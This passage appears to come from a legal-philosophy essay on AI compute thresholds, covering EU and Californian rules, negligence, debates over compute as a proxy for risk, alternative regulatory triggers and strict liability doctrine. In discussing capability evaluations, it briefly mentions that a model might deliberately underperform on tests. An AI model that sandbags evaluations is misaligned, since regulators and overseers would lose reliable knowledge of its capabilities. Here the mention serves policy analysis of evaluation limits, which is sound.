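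R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, raised a similar worry about how legislatures define offences. Requiring the prosecution to prove every element of an offence protects nobody if the legislature has left out whatever made the conduct wrong. Hart called strict liability in criminal law "odious" for a related reason, though he allowed that an overriding social good might justify it. Andrew Ashworth, a scholar of criminal law, warned that governments can also evade the presumption of innocence by using civil procedures instead of criminal ones. His warning is relevant to the American statutes, whose penalties are civil.

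Duff accepts that some regulatory offences are legitimate. In his view, a driver who breaks the speed limit without endangering anyone still does wrong by claiming a right to decide for himself what the rule has settled for everyone. He also distinguishes having to answer for something from being liable to condemnation if the answer is inadequate. A developer that submits test results is answering to a regulator, but it faces no charge, and nobody will condemn it for building a model that turned out to be powerful. The presumption of innocence therefore does not apply at that stage.

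The presumption of innocence may have some bearing when the European Commission imposes a fine. The Strasbourg court considers the nature and severity of a penalty as well as its name, so a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover might count as criminal under Article 6. If the Commission fined a provider for not notifying it of a model, it could then use the compute presumption to help prove that the model had high-impact capabilities and so required notification. This resembles the step from possession to liability in Salabiaku's case.

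The AI Act is nevertheless easier to defend than the customs rule was. When Salabiaku was convicted, the Customs Code barred French courts from acquitting for lack of intent, whereas the Commission must find that a provider acted intentionally or negligently before fining it. The provider can also contest the presumption without proving anything as hard to establish as *force majeure*. The presumption of innocence would be a stronger objection if a state fined companies for honest mistakes, but even then the objection would be to the penalty clause, and it would apply equally if the duty covered every developer regardless of compute.

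### How blame can return

Critics of dismissing the first complaint can reply that people will treat the classification as an accusation whatever the statute means by it. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models "with systemic risk", and a hospital choosing between two suppliers may not read the definitions. The presumption of innocence applies outside court too, because official words can do damage there. The 1995 judgment in *Allenet de Ribemont v. France* extended the guarantee to public authorities other than courts, as Judge Mifsud Bonnici acknowledged in a partly dissenting opinion. In that case, senior French police officers had told a press conference that a man they had just arrested was one of the instigators of a murder.

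The Commission does not accuse anyone of an offence by listing a model, so the legal parallel fails, but the "systemic risk" label may still mislead. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that "systemic risk" in the AI Act stands in for uncertainty about what general-purpose models might do, and is not a rigorous or quantifiable category. The Act also sorts AI systems into several tiers of risk but general-purpose models into only two groups, those with systemic risk and those without. A model that barely crosses the threshold therefore gets the same label as the most dangerous model. Buyers who read the label as a finding that a model is dangerous will often be wrong.

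The label could also work in the developer's favour. Carey worries that models that comply with the extra obligations will look safer than anyone has shown them to be, and a company might be glad to appear on an official list of the most capable models. Which effect is stronger depends on how buyers behave, which a conceptual argument like Carey's cannot establish. In any case, the stigma argument is a good reason to rename the European category, but not to change its threshold or duties. California imposes duties at a higher threshold under the term "frontier model", which carries little suggestion of wrongdoing.

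A second reply is that failing to perform a triggered duty is itself a fault, so the law makes blame possible. That is true of every duty. Only car owners can be at fault for failing to insure a car, but compulsory insurance does not blame them for owning one. A fine becomes unfair if the company could not have complied or could not have known about the duty, and Hart's requirement of a fair opportunity rules out such fines.

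The objection is stronger in negligence law, where training scale may be used as evidence. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 article, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues suggest that courts could consider training compute even where no statute sets a threshold. A plaintiff in a negligence case must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm through that failure. Courts generally limit liability to harms that the defendant could have foreseen. Pistillo and colleagues argue that because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a developer could foresee that a very large model might do more harm, attract criminals, or tempt thieves to steal its weights. If a company has publicly promised to match its safeguards to its models' capabilities, compute could also help a court decide what precautions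 it owed.

This would make scale relevant to fault in a way that the threshold statutes do not. But foreseeability is only part of negligence. A surgeon can foresee that a patient may die and still operate carefully. A high compute figure may show that the developer should have looked for certain dangers, but not that it failed to look. Pistillo and colleagues treat compute as one factor among several, alongside the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the setting in which people use it. Once test results exist, they will usually be better evidence of what the developer could foresee than the compute figure is.

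The triggered duties create a further difficulty for the developer. A company that complies will have written down which dangers it considered and what its testers found, and a plaintiff's lawyer could use that record against it. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that when AI companies acknowledge possible misuse, this tends to support the conclusion that the misuse is foreseeable. American courts increasingly accept a criminal's intervention as a defence only if the company could not have foreseen it. Some courts, however, have shielded gun manufacturers even from claims about foreseeable misuse, and AI developers might benefit from similar decisions.

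Breaking a threshold statute could also count against a developer in court. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat a violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was designed to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred. A law that requires cybersecurity for model weights is plausibly designed to protect people harmed by a thief who steals the weights, but a deadline for filing a company's address is not. Complying helps a developer less than a violation hurts it, because courts typically treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care.

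Crossing the threshold brings a real disadvantage, because a developer just below it has no statutory duty to breach and less paperwork to disclose. Yet the evidence would still concern the developer's conduct: what it knew, what it omitted and what it promised. A company that learns of a danger because the law required it to look is in a worse legal position than one that never looked, but it is hard to see how that gives it a right to remain ignorant.

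### A developer just over the line

Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion trains a general-purpose model with 100 billion parameters on 18.5 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the training takes about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the European threshold.

In the first case, the company notifies the Commission on time, evaluates the model, secures it and finds nothing alarming. The model goes on sale and harms nobody. The company has performed its role, so there is nothing to blame it for, and nobody has held it at fault. The presumption about the model may have been false, in which case the company has spent money checking a harmless product. It can reasonably ask whether the threshold is in the right place or whether the public should share the cost.

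In the second case, the company budgeted for 9 × 10^24 FLOP, extended the training run without recalculating the total, and didn't notify the Commission. If the Commission finds that the failure was negligent, it may fine the company up to €30 million, which is 3 percent of its turnover. The company is then to blame for not tracking a figure it could have known. A company that deliberately hid the run would be more to blame, while one that kept careful records but relied on a measuring tool with an undetectable fault might not be to blame at all. The missed notification doesn't prove in any of these variations that the model is dangerous or that the company tested it badly. If the model later caused harm, an injured person would still have to connect the harm to something the company did or failed to do.

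In the third case, the company does everything the AI Act requires, and a criminal then uses the model to write malicious software that shuts down an American hospital. The criminal is plainly to blame. The model may be part of the cause, but this does not settle whether its developer is liable. If the hospital sues for negligence, it could cite the training compute, and more persuasively the company's own risk assessment, as evidence that the company could foresee such an attack. It would also have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. If other developers routinely block requests like the criminal's, and this company had decided not to because the filter annoyed its customers, a court could find it negligent despite its complying with the Act, and would be blaming it for that decision.

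If instead the company had tested for such misuse with the best available methods and installed the safeguards that a careful developer would, the negligence claim should fail. Only a rule of strict liability, which does not require fault, could then make the company pay. In neither case would the company be at fault for using 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 9 × 10^24. The compute figure helps the hospital's case only to the extent that models trained with that much compute are more likely to be able to write such software.

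## Is training compute a good enough sign of danger?

If the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer is right, the complaint about judgment by category applies to every law. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), he argued that every rule generalises, so the useful questions are whether the generalisation is sound and whether its errors are tolerable. One of his examples was mandatory retirement for airline pilots. A rule that grounds pilots at 60 relies on the fact that some health problems become more common with age, but it also grounds many pilots who are fit. The rule is over-inclusive because it catches these harmless cases, and under-inclusive because it misses dangerous ones, such as a 40-year-old pilot with an undiagnosed heart condition.

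Schauer argued that a generalisation can be sound even if it is false of most of the cases it covers. Most bulldogs may have healthy hips, but if bad hips are more common in bulldogs than in other dogs, a buyer has a reason to check. He thought a society might still refuse to act on some sound generalisations, such as those about race, because using them does harm. Generalisations about training compute probably don't belong in that group, since companies choose how much compute to use.

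He also did not think that judging each case individually avoids generalisation. A pilot's medical examination involves generalising from results in a clinic to what will happen in the cockpit. Testing an AI model involves the same kind of generalisation, so both of the methods Governor Newsom contrasted, counting computations and evaluating "actual risks", provide indirect evidence, though compute may still be the worse kind.

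### The dispute in 2024

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024), both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the fullest case for using compute as a sign of danger. They argued that more compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, and that models with a lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage because criminals can misuse them for more dangerous purposes and more people rely on them.

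The link between compute and loss has the best support. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which typically take the form

loss ≈ E + k × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, E is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used, and k and α are positive constants estimated from experiments. As C grows, loss falls smoothly towards E, with no abrupt change at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. A scaling law can therefore support treating compute as evidence of capability, but it doesn't show where to set a threshold.

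The other links are weaker. Heim and Koessler mention tasks at which larger models did worse, and abilities that seemed to appear suddenly while loss was falling gradually. How dangerous a capability is also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps defenders as much as attackers, and how well society copes with attacks. Combining imperfect links weakens the overall correlation further. As an invented example, suppose compute affects risk only through loss and capability, and the correlation at each of the three links is 0.8. In a simple linear model, the correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. This is why Heim and Koessler could believe in every link and still call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

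Heim and Koessler defended training compute as a sign of danger mainly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. With a given training method, a developer cannot use much less compute without getting a weaker model. Developers that use more compute also tend to have more resources. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting chips for a final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, not counting staff or earlier experiments. They recommended using compute as a first filter to identify which developers must notify the government and test their models. The safeguards each developer needed would then depend on the test results. Some precautions, such as protecting the model against theft during training, could apply from the start if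 the developer could drop them once they proved unnecessary.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Sara Hooker then led Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, a language model developer that such rules might one day bind. She argued that better data, training methods and model designs were weakening the link between compute and performance. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score by a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 easily beat the 180-billion-parameter Falcon.

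This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares parameter counts, not training compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 4 × 10^24. Llama had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used roughly a fifth of the compute. It was still the better model, so Hooker's point stands, but the difference in compute is smaller than the difference in parameters. Both models also fell below every threshold then in force for general-purpose models. Llama was newer, and comparing models of different ages shows that training methods improve, but not that compute is a poor guide to which of this year's models are the most capable.

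Defenders of thresholds rely on the narrower claim that the leading models tend to be those trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after Newsom's veto, conceded that small models sometimes beat large ones but observed that the leading language models had consistently used the most training compute. If a new danger first appears in the leading models, a threshold only has to identify those models.

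Hooker's other arguments bear more directly on fairness. If two developers use the same amount of compute and only one trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, the threshold treats them alike. A threshold may also penalise multilingual models, which need extra compute for each language they cover. A company that serves speakers of forty languages could therefore exceed the threshold even if its model is no more capable in any one language than a rival's English-only model that stays below it. The rule would then repeatedly catch harmless models from the same kind of developer, rather than catching them at random. Hooker also noted that President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. One model had already exceeded it sixfold but did not appear to pose a decidedly different risk from its predecessors.

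Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on Hooker's essay, warned that models above a compute threshold might attract disproportionate scrutiny without being any riskier than models below it. It contrasted compute thresholds with those for low birth weight and for obstacles near airports, where the link between the measurement and the harm is well established. The comparison is fair but limited. Doctors established the link between birth weight and illness by observing many births, but nobody can establish a link between compute and catastrophe that way, because it would mean waiting for many catastrophes to happen.

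Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. Both sides agreed that compute is a crude measure of risk. Hooker wanted regulators to use an index of several measures instead of compute alone, and to let the threshold adjust automatically to the models released each year. Heim and Koessler thought a crude measure was good enough to decide whom to examine.

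### Reinforcement learning, distillation and inference

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, strengthened Hooker's side. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train it to reason at length before answering. The policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan wrote in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that o1 did significantly better in mathematics and coding than any other leading model, and that o1-mini, a much smaller version, did significantly better than many of them. They thought that o1-mini was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

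Reinforcement learning makes it harder to compare models by their total training compute. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, because later stages usually added about 1 percent. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent of the total. The European and Californian rules count later training. But one operation used for reinforcement learning may improve a model's reasoning far more than one used for pre-training, and a simple total counts both equally.

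Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes this as separating a deployed model's capabilities from the original training run, because the small model retains much of the large one's performance. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months. If a large model has dangerous abilities, a small one distilled from it may acquire some of them, and the small model's developer may have no duties.

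The thresholds don't count inference compute, the computation a model uses each time it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute can usually make up for about a hundredfold less training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26. That much inference would be ruinously expensive for a company answering millions of routine questions, but a criminal with one difficult question might be willing to pay for it.

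Training compute is still of some use as a sign of danger despite these developments. Heim and Koessler expected that improvements after pre-training would help large models as well, sometimes more than small ones, and would rarely move a model ahead by several generations. If every developer adopts the same methods, the models with the most training compute may still lead. The success of o1-mini in mathematics and coding is evidence against this, though some of its advantage came from OpenAI using the new method before its competitors did.

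Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, goes further and calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". The paper reviews others' findings and doesn't measure the relationship itself. Compute could fail to determine capability and still be the best single predictor of it, and Ansari still recommends thresholds as a "pre-screen" for models that may be highly capable, which is close to Heim and Koessler's position. But a developer can now infer less from being below the threshold. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers how governments could restrain the development of dangerous AI, a training threshold is effective only if models below it remain non-dangerous. A first filter can still be useful if some dangerous models fall below it, but each one gives developers above the threshold a stronger complaint about unequal treatment.

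### Drift in both directions

A fixed threshold becomes less accurate even if compute remains a good guide to which models are ahead. Let C0 be the compute that a certain capability requires today, and suppose that better methods divide this amount by g every year. After t years, the compute needed is

C0 / g^t

Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The central figure makes g about 3. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP would then take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, still just above the European threshold of 10^25. If g were 6, it would take about 2.8 × 10^24, and a developer could obtain it without crossing any threshold. The compute needed would fall below 10^25 after about 25 months if g were 3, and after about 15 months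 if g were 6. Such progress makes a threshold more under-inclusive.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models. This becomes less plausible as the largest training runs grow. Their compute has increased about fourfold a year, and published estimates for the largest reach about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the Act's threshold.

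If compute grows fourfold each year and methods become three times as efficient, the leading models improve as if their compute were growing twelvefold a year. At that rate, a fiftyfold gap in compute amounts to about 19 months (1.57 years) of progress, since 12^1.57 is about 50. By this rough calculation, a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP would be about as capable as the best model of a year and a half earlier. This assumes that all developers have access to the same methods and that capability depends only on compute and efficiency, neither of which is quite true.

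A new model that only matches the best model of a year and a half earlier is dangerous if that older model was. If testers examined the older model thoroughly and found no serious danger, covering its present-day equivalents achieves little, and the regulator should raise the threshold. If the older model was already dangerous, the regulator should lower the threshold, because reproducing the same danger takes less compute each year. Whether fairness to developers calls for a higher or lower threshold therefore depends on how dangerous the older model was, which training compute doesn't measure.

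Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time also depends on what the law is meant to identify. Heim and Koessler read the EU AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as relative to the leading models, so the threshold should rise as those models advance. The ability to cause mass casualties is a more fixed standard, and a threshold based on it should fall as methods improve, though better defences could justify leaving it unchanged. Efficiency gains also let more developers reach any given capability, so a lower threshold would increasingly burden start-ups and universities. Heim and Koessler think the Act's instruction to take account of "increased hardware efficiency" may reflect a misunderstanding, because cheaper chips let more companies afford 10^25 operations but do not make a model trained with that number any more dangerous.

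### How many models cross the line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports estimates that, in April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) and two with more than 10^26. Those figures are eighteen months old, and the present ones are almost certainly higher. The paper projected that the world's AI compute would grow about fourfold a year. It assumed that 30 to 40 percent of that compute would go to training released models, divided among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90 percent range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, projects over 200 models above 10^26 by 2030.

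The number of models with legal duties will differ from both forecasts, because some developers won't offer their models in Europe and some models predate the rules. Even so, the forecasts imply that thresholds introduced for a handful of exceptional models will soon cover many ordinary ones. A threshold set relative to the largest training run would avoid this. Kumar and Manning forecast that about 14 to 16 models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest. But a developer could not know far in advance whether it would be covered, because that would depend on what its competitors trained.

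Outsiders cannot count these models exactly, since many developers do not publish their training compute. To find large models from lesser-known developers, Epoch AI looked for benchmark scores at least as good as those of the weaker models known to have exceeded 10^25. That is a sensible way to search, but it makes the resulting list poor evidence that compute and capability are correlated, because Epoch chose which models to consider partly by their capability.

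### Thirty harmless models

Counting the models above a training compute threshold does not show how many of them are dangerous, and no reliable figure exists. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of the 40 models above the threshold are dangerous, as are 5 of the 1,960 models below it. Three quarters of the models above the threshold would then be harmless, and a third of all dangerous models would be below it.

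Schauer's test supports the generalisation that models above the compute threshold are dangerous, even though most of them are harmless. A model above the threshold has a one-in-four chance of being dangerous, compared with about one in 390 for a model below it, which makes it nearly a hundred times as likely to be dangerous.

Using the threshold to decide which models to test also makes financial sense. At the earlier figures, each test costs $5 million and catching a dangerous model prevents $1 billion of damage. Testing the 40 models above the threshold would therefore cost $200 million and prevent $10 billion of damage, while testing the other 1,960 would cost $9.8 billion and prevent $5 billion. A government that wanted to minimise total losses would test only the models above the threshold.

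The developers of the 30 harmless models can accept this arithmetic and still object. Together they pay $150 million for tests their models turned out not to need, while the benefit goes mostly to people who would otherwise have been harmed by other companies' models. A low total cost can still fall heavily on a few developers, and the public has no right to impose losses on them merely because it gains more than they lose. A developer with a large profit might hardly notice $5 million, but that expense could determine whether a university or start-up goes ahead with a project.

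The best answer to these developers is that nobody, including them, can pick out the harmless 30 before testing. Each has a model with a one-in-four chance of being dangerous, and each benefits from society checking such models, including those of its competitors. A developer that would want the other 39 tested has trouble explaining why its own model should be exempt.

This answer justifies a test, but one chance in four is still too low to justify the ban on a $500 million model considered earlier. It also applies only while nobody knows whether a particular model is dangerous. Once a thorough test has shown that the model is harmless, any further duties on its developer need another justification. Finally, the answer assumes that all models above the threshold are about equally likely to be dangerous. If everyone knew that multilingual models were dangerous less often than other models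 of their size, their developers could fairly ask for a separate threshold.

The developers of the 30 covered models might also point to the 5 dangerous models below the threshold, whose developers pay nothing. They are right that the rule treats these competitors too leniently. But testing those 5 models would not lower costs for the developers of the 30, and abolishing the threshold would leave 15 dangerous models untested instead of 5. The comparison is a reason to extend the law to more models where that is affordable, but only a weak reason to relieve the developers it already covers. It matters more if the two groups compete for the same customers, because the exemption then gives the more dangerous product a commercial advantage.

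### Other ways of choosing whom to regulate

The strength of an objection to compute also depends on whether there is a better alternative. The most direct alternative would be to regulate models according to their estimated risk, as some industries do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites an American aviation standard under which a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 as unacceptable. Engineers can estimate such figures from long experience and detailed models of how things fail. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk still too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions, but they would use them to help decide which capabilities should cause concern.

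**Capability evaluations**, the next most direct method, use standard tests or examination by experts to check whether a model can help with, say, a cyberattack. In a first-pass ranking based on their own judgment, Heim and Koessler rated evaluations' correlation with risk as medium to high and training compute's as medium. But a model must exist before anyone can evaluate it, which is too late for precautions during training. Testers also struggle to prove that a model lacks an ability, because a small change in the wording of a request can bring it out. A company could choose lenient tests, and a model might deliberately underperform. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests for known dangers don't address unknown ones, and suggests using the results to adjust the compute threshold over time.

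Evaluations have a drawback as a trigger, because if duties apply only once someone has found a dangerous ability, developers have a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this incentive "quite perverse", since the public relies on developers to discover such dangers. Requiring all developers to run the tests would remove the incentive and treat them equally, but Transformer's article predicted that the cost would put many start-ups out of business. Several critics who wanted to protect small developers from thresholds would therefore have reason to dislike this alternative, even though it looks the fairest.

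Revenue is easy to measure and shows roughly who can afford to comply, but it is a poor sign of danger. A profitable company may develop only modest models, while a start-up with no sales may spend its investors' money on a very powerful one. American legislators, including California's, have mostly used revenue to decide which developers above the compute threshold should have heavier duties.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop the model-based trigger and regulate the company instead. In their illustrative wording, the law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They accept proxies in general, since "the law uses proxies all the time", but object that training compute is a property of a model, while some risks arise from the company and don't depend on how much compute went into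 any one model. For example, a company might let a rival steal a powerful training method, fail to notice that an employee was sabotaging its safety systems, or combine many small models into a dangerous whole.

They also predict that a spending threshold would need less frequent revision, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. They liken AI to banking, where regulators supervise the institution continuously because a failure in its processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators, by contrast, approve individual products, which usually stay the same after they leave the factory.

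In the invented example, suppose that companies spending over $1 billion developed all 40 large models and 2 of the 5 dangerous small ones. A law covering everything those companies did would cover 12 of the 15 dangerous models, compared with 10 under the compute threshold. It would also treat a company's large and small models alike. But it would not cover the 3 dangerous models from smaller companies, and it could cover a company whose models were all harmless. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal thus replaces one category with a broader one. The new category may be better, but someone who objects in principle to judging by category has no reason to prefer it.

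They reasonably ask whether a compute total should include failed training runs or the compute used to generate artificial training data, and they warn that states might answer differently. Their own trigger would cause similar disputes, because regulators would have to decide which salaries, chips and experiments count as research on "advanced" AI. Accountants have more practice with such questions, which is some advantage.

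**Regulating uses** would place duties on those who apply a model for a particular purpose. This most naturally answers the complaint about misuse by others, and it suits harms such as discrimination in hiring, where the context matters more than the model. It is less suitable for dangers that arise during training or that users cannot detect. It can also cover far more people. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that had a material effect on access to jobs, banking and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought its wording might cover a firm that merely advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. The bill exempted small businesses as users, but many harmless uses would still have required paperwork.

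| Trigger | Accuracy as a sign of danger | When it is known | Cost of applying it | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Moderate, and weaker as inference and distillation spread | Before training | Low | Dangerous small models escape; harmless large ones are caught |
| Capability evaluations | Better, but they can miss hidden or unforeseen abilities | During or after training | High if every developer must test | Good if everyone is tested; otherwise it favours those who don't look |
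| Revenue | Poor | After each financial year | Low | Similar burdens for companies with similar means, whatever their models |
| Research spending, with regulation of the company | Uncertain; covers risks outside any one model | Before or during the year | Fairly low | All of a company's models count; dangerous small companies escape |
| Uses | Good for harms that depend on context, poor for those arising in training | Once someone plans a use | High, because it covers many users | Similar uses have similar duties, whoever built the model |

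No single trigger does well in every column, but a law can use two in succession, with compute determining which models are evaluated and the evaluations determining which need safeguards. If evaluations of the 40 models above the compute threshold correctly identified 90 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the harmless ones, they would flag 9 of the 10 dangerous models and 3 of the 30 harmless ones. Of the 12 developers that then had to add costly safeguards, 9 would have a dangerous model, compared with 10 of 40 if compute alone triggered the safeguards. The other 27 developers of harmless models would pay only for the test. The 5 dangerous models below the threshold would remain untested unless the law had another way to reach them, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model regardless of its compute.

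## Why does the law make some people pay without fault?

The law makes other blameless people pay besides developers who must pay to test harmless models. Under tort law, the part of civil law that deals with injuries, people who blast rock or keep wild animals must pay for the harm they cause, even if they took all reasonable care. Judges and scholars have argued over this rule, called strict liability, since the nineteenth century. If any of their reasons for it are good, a law can make blameless people pay without treating them unfairly.

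### The reservoir and the mine

John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir for their mill, close to Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. The site had old mine shafts beneath it, only partly filled with soil and rubbish. As the reservoir filled, water broke through the shafts and flooded the mine. The engineer and contractor had noticed the shafts and been careless about them, but they were independent contractors, so the mill owners were not liable for their negligence. The owners themselves did not know of any danger.

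In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords made the owners of a reservoir pay even though they were not at fault. It approved a rule that Mr Justice Blackburn had stated in the lower court: a person who brings onto his land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in at his peril. He could excuse himself by showing that the escape was the victim's fault, or perhaps an act of God, but not by showing that he had taken care. Blackburn thought the rule was fair because no mischief could have happened without the owner's act, and he applied it to reservoirs as well as straying cattle, leaking privies and fumes from alkali works.

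Lord Cairns, the Lord Chancellor, limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land. If water had collected through the "natural" use of the land and then run into the mine, the miner could not have complained. The mill owners were liable because they had brought in water "in quantities and in a manner" that did not result from working the land. Lord Cairns's distinction matched two earlier cases. In *Smith v. Kenrick*, a mine owner who merely let water drain into the mine below owed nothing. In *Baird v. Williamson*, an owner who pumped up extra water that ran into the mine below had to pay, although he had not been negligent.

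### The American tests

American courts took up the rule through the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often adopt the Restatements, though they are not statutes. The first, in 1938, imposed liability for "ultrahazardous" activities. A 1978 Alaska decision on stored explosives, published by Justia, quotes its two conditions: the activity had to involve a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care could not eliminate, and it could not be a matter of common usage.

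Section 519 of the Restatement (Second), published in 1977, makes anyone who carries on an "abnormally dangerous" activity liable for the resulting harm despite the utmost care. It covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a truck carrying dynamite runs over a pedestrian without exploding, the ordinary rules of negligence apply. Section 520 gives courts six factors to consider:

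- whether there is a high degree of risk of some harm to people or property;
- how likely it is that the harm will be great;
- whether reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk;
- how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage;
- whether the activity is inappropriate to the place;
- how far its danger outweighs its value to the community.

A court weighs these factors together. Concurring in the Washington case *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co.*, Pearson wrote that the first two factors could not support strict liability on their own, so great danger alone is not enough.

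Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) reduced the list to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be one of common usage. *Robust Rationales, Slender Doctrines* (2009) points out that the activity's value is no longer a direct factor. A useful activity can therefore be called abnormally dangerous, so the label is harder to read as a criticism.

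The victim must still prove causation. In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling*, which Open Casebook reproduces, a family claimed that blasting had damaged their property. Maine's highest court adopted sections 519 and 520 but sent the case back to the trial court because the parties disputed whether the blasting had caused the damage.

### Quantity and place

Rylands' reservoir held only water, which is harmless in small amounts. The House of Lords returned to the case in *Transco v Stockport* (2003, text on judy.legal) and noted that the reservoir was no "mere pond". It covered an acre and a half and held over 4 million gallons.

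Other English cases distinguish between small and large amounts. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), a malicious intruder made a fourth-floor bathroom overflow, and the water ruined a dealer's books two floors below. The building's manager was not liable, because an ordinary bathroom does not create a high risk. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), a tannery's chemicals had polluted the city's water. The tannery was not liable, because it could not reasonably have foreseen the pollution. But the House of Lords called the storage of substantial quantities of chemicals on industrial premises "an almost classic case of non-natural use". Neither court set a volume above which a use became non-natural. The judges treated quantity as evidence of how much damage an escape could do, and considered it together with how people were using the substance.

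The importance of place is less settled. Section 520 makes it a factor, which is partly why blasting in a city is more likely to attract strict liability than blasting in a desert. According to the appeal judgment published by the Maryland Courts, a trial court found that driving piles for waterfront homes at Baltimore's Inner Harbor was not abnormally dangerous. Pile driving is to be expected at a harbour. In *Cambridge Water*, however, the judges said that local custom would not have protected the tannery if it had foreseen the harm, even though its village had had tanneries for over 350 years.

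### If nobody is at fault, why should the injurer pay?

The oldest objection to strict liability is that it makes people pay when they have done nothing wrong. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, finds this objection in *Weaver v. Ward*, an English case from 1616. The judges discussed a man who fires a musket just as someone runs in front of it. If the shooter is, in their words, "utterly without" fault, there seems to be no better reason to make him pay for the injury than to make a passer-by pay.

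But the injured person is usually faultless too. If the court doesn't make the shooter pay, the victim bears the loss, so an innocent person is burdened either way. This weakens the objection, but it doesn't show that the victim should win. A defender of strict liability still has to explain what, other than fault, makes it fairer for the injurer to pay.

George Fletcher argued that people have a right to equal security. Everyone exposes the neighbours to some risk by keeping pets, raising children or having friends round, and these risks roughly cancel out. A person who brings an unruly horse into the city exposes the neighbours to more danger than they return, and should pay if it hurts somebody. Similarly, an aircraft endangers the people below, who do not endanger it, so its owner is strictly liable for damage on the ground. Two aircraft endanger each other about equally, so after a collision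 a pilot can recover only by showing that the other was negligent. Rylands' reservoir likewise created a risk that the miners did not return. Fletcher thought the case should have gone the other way if it had arisen in "textile country", where every mill had its own reservoir.

Strict liability doesn't require the activity to be wrong. Fletcher accepts that society may want some people to bear more risk than others, and he would not necessarily ban the activity or punish the people who do it. Compensation makes up for the security the victim has lost. He also allows excuses, even under strict liability. In a Utah case, blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm into killing 230 of their young, and the farmer lost the case because nobody could have anticipated it. The court treated this as a question of causation, but Fletcher sees it as excusable ignorance. Such excuses are rare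 because most blasters know that blasting is dangerous and choose to do it.

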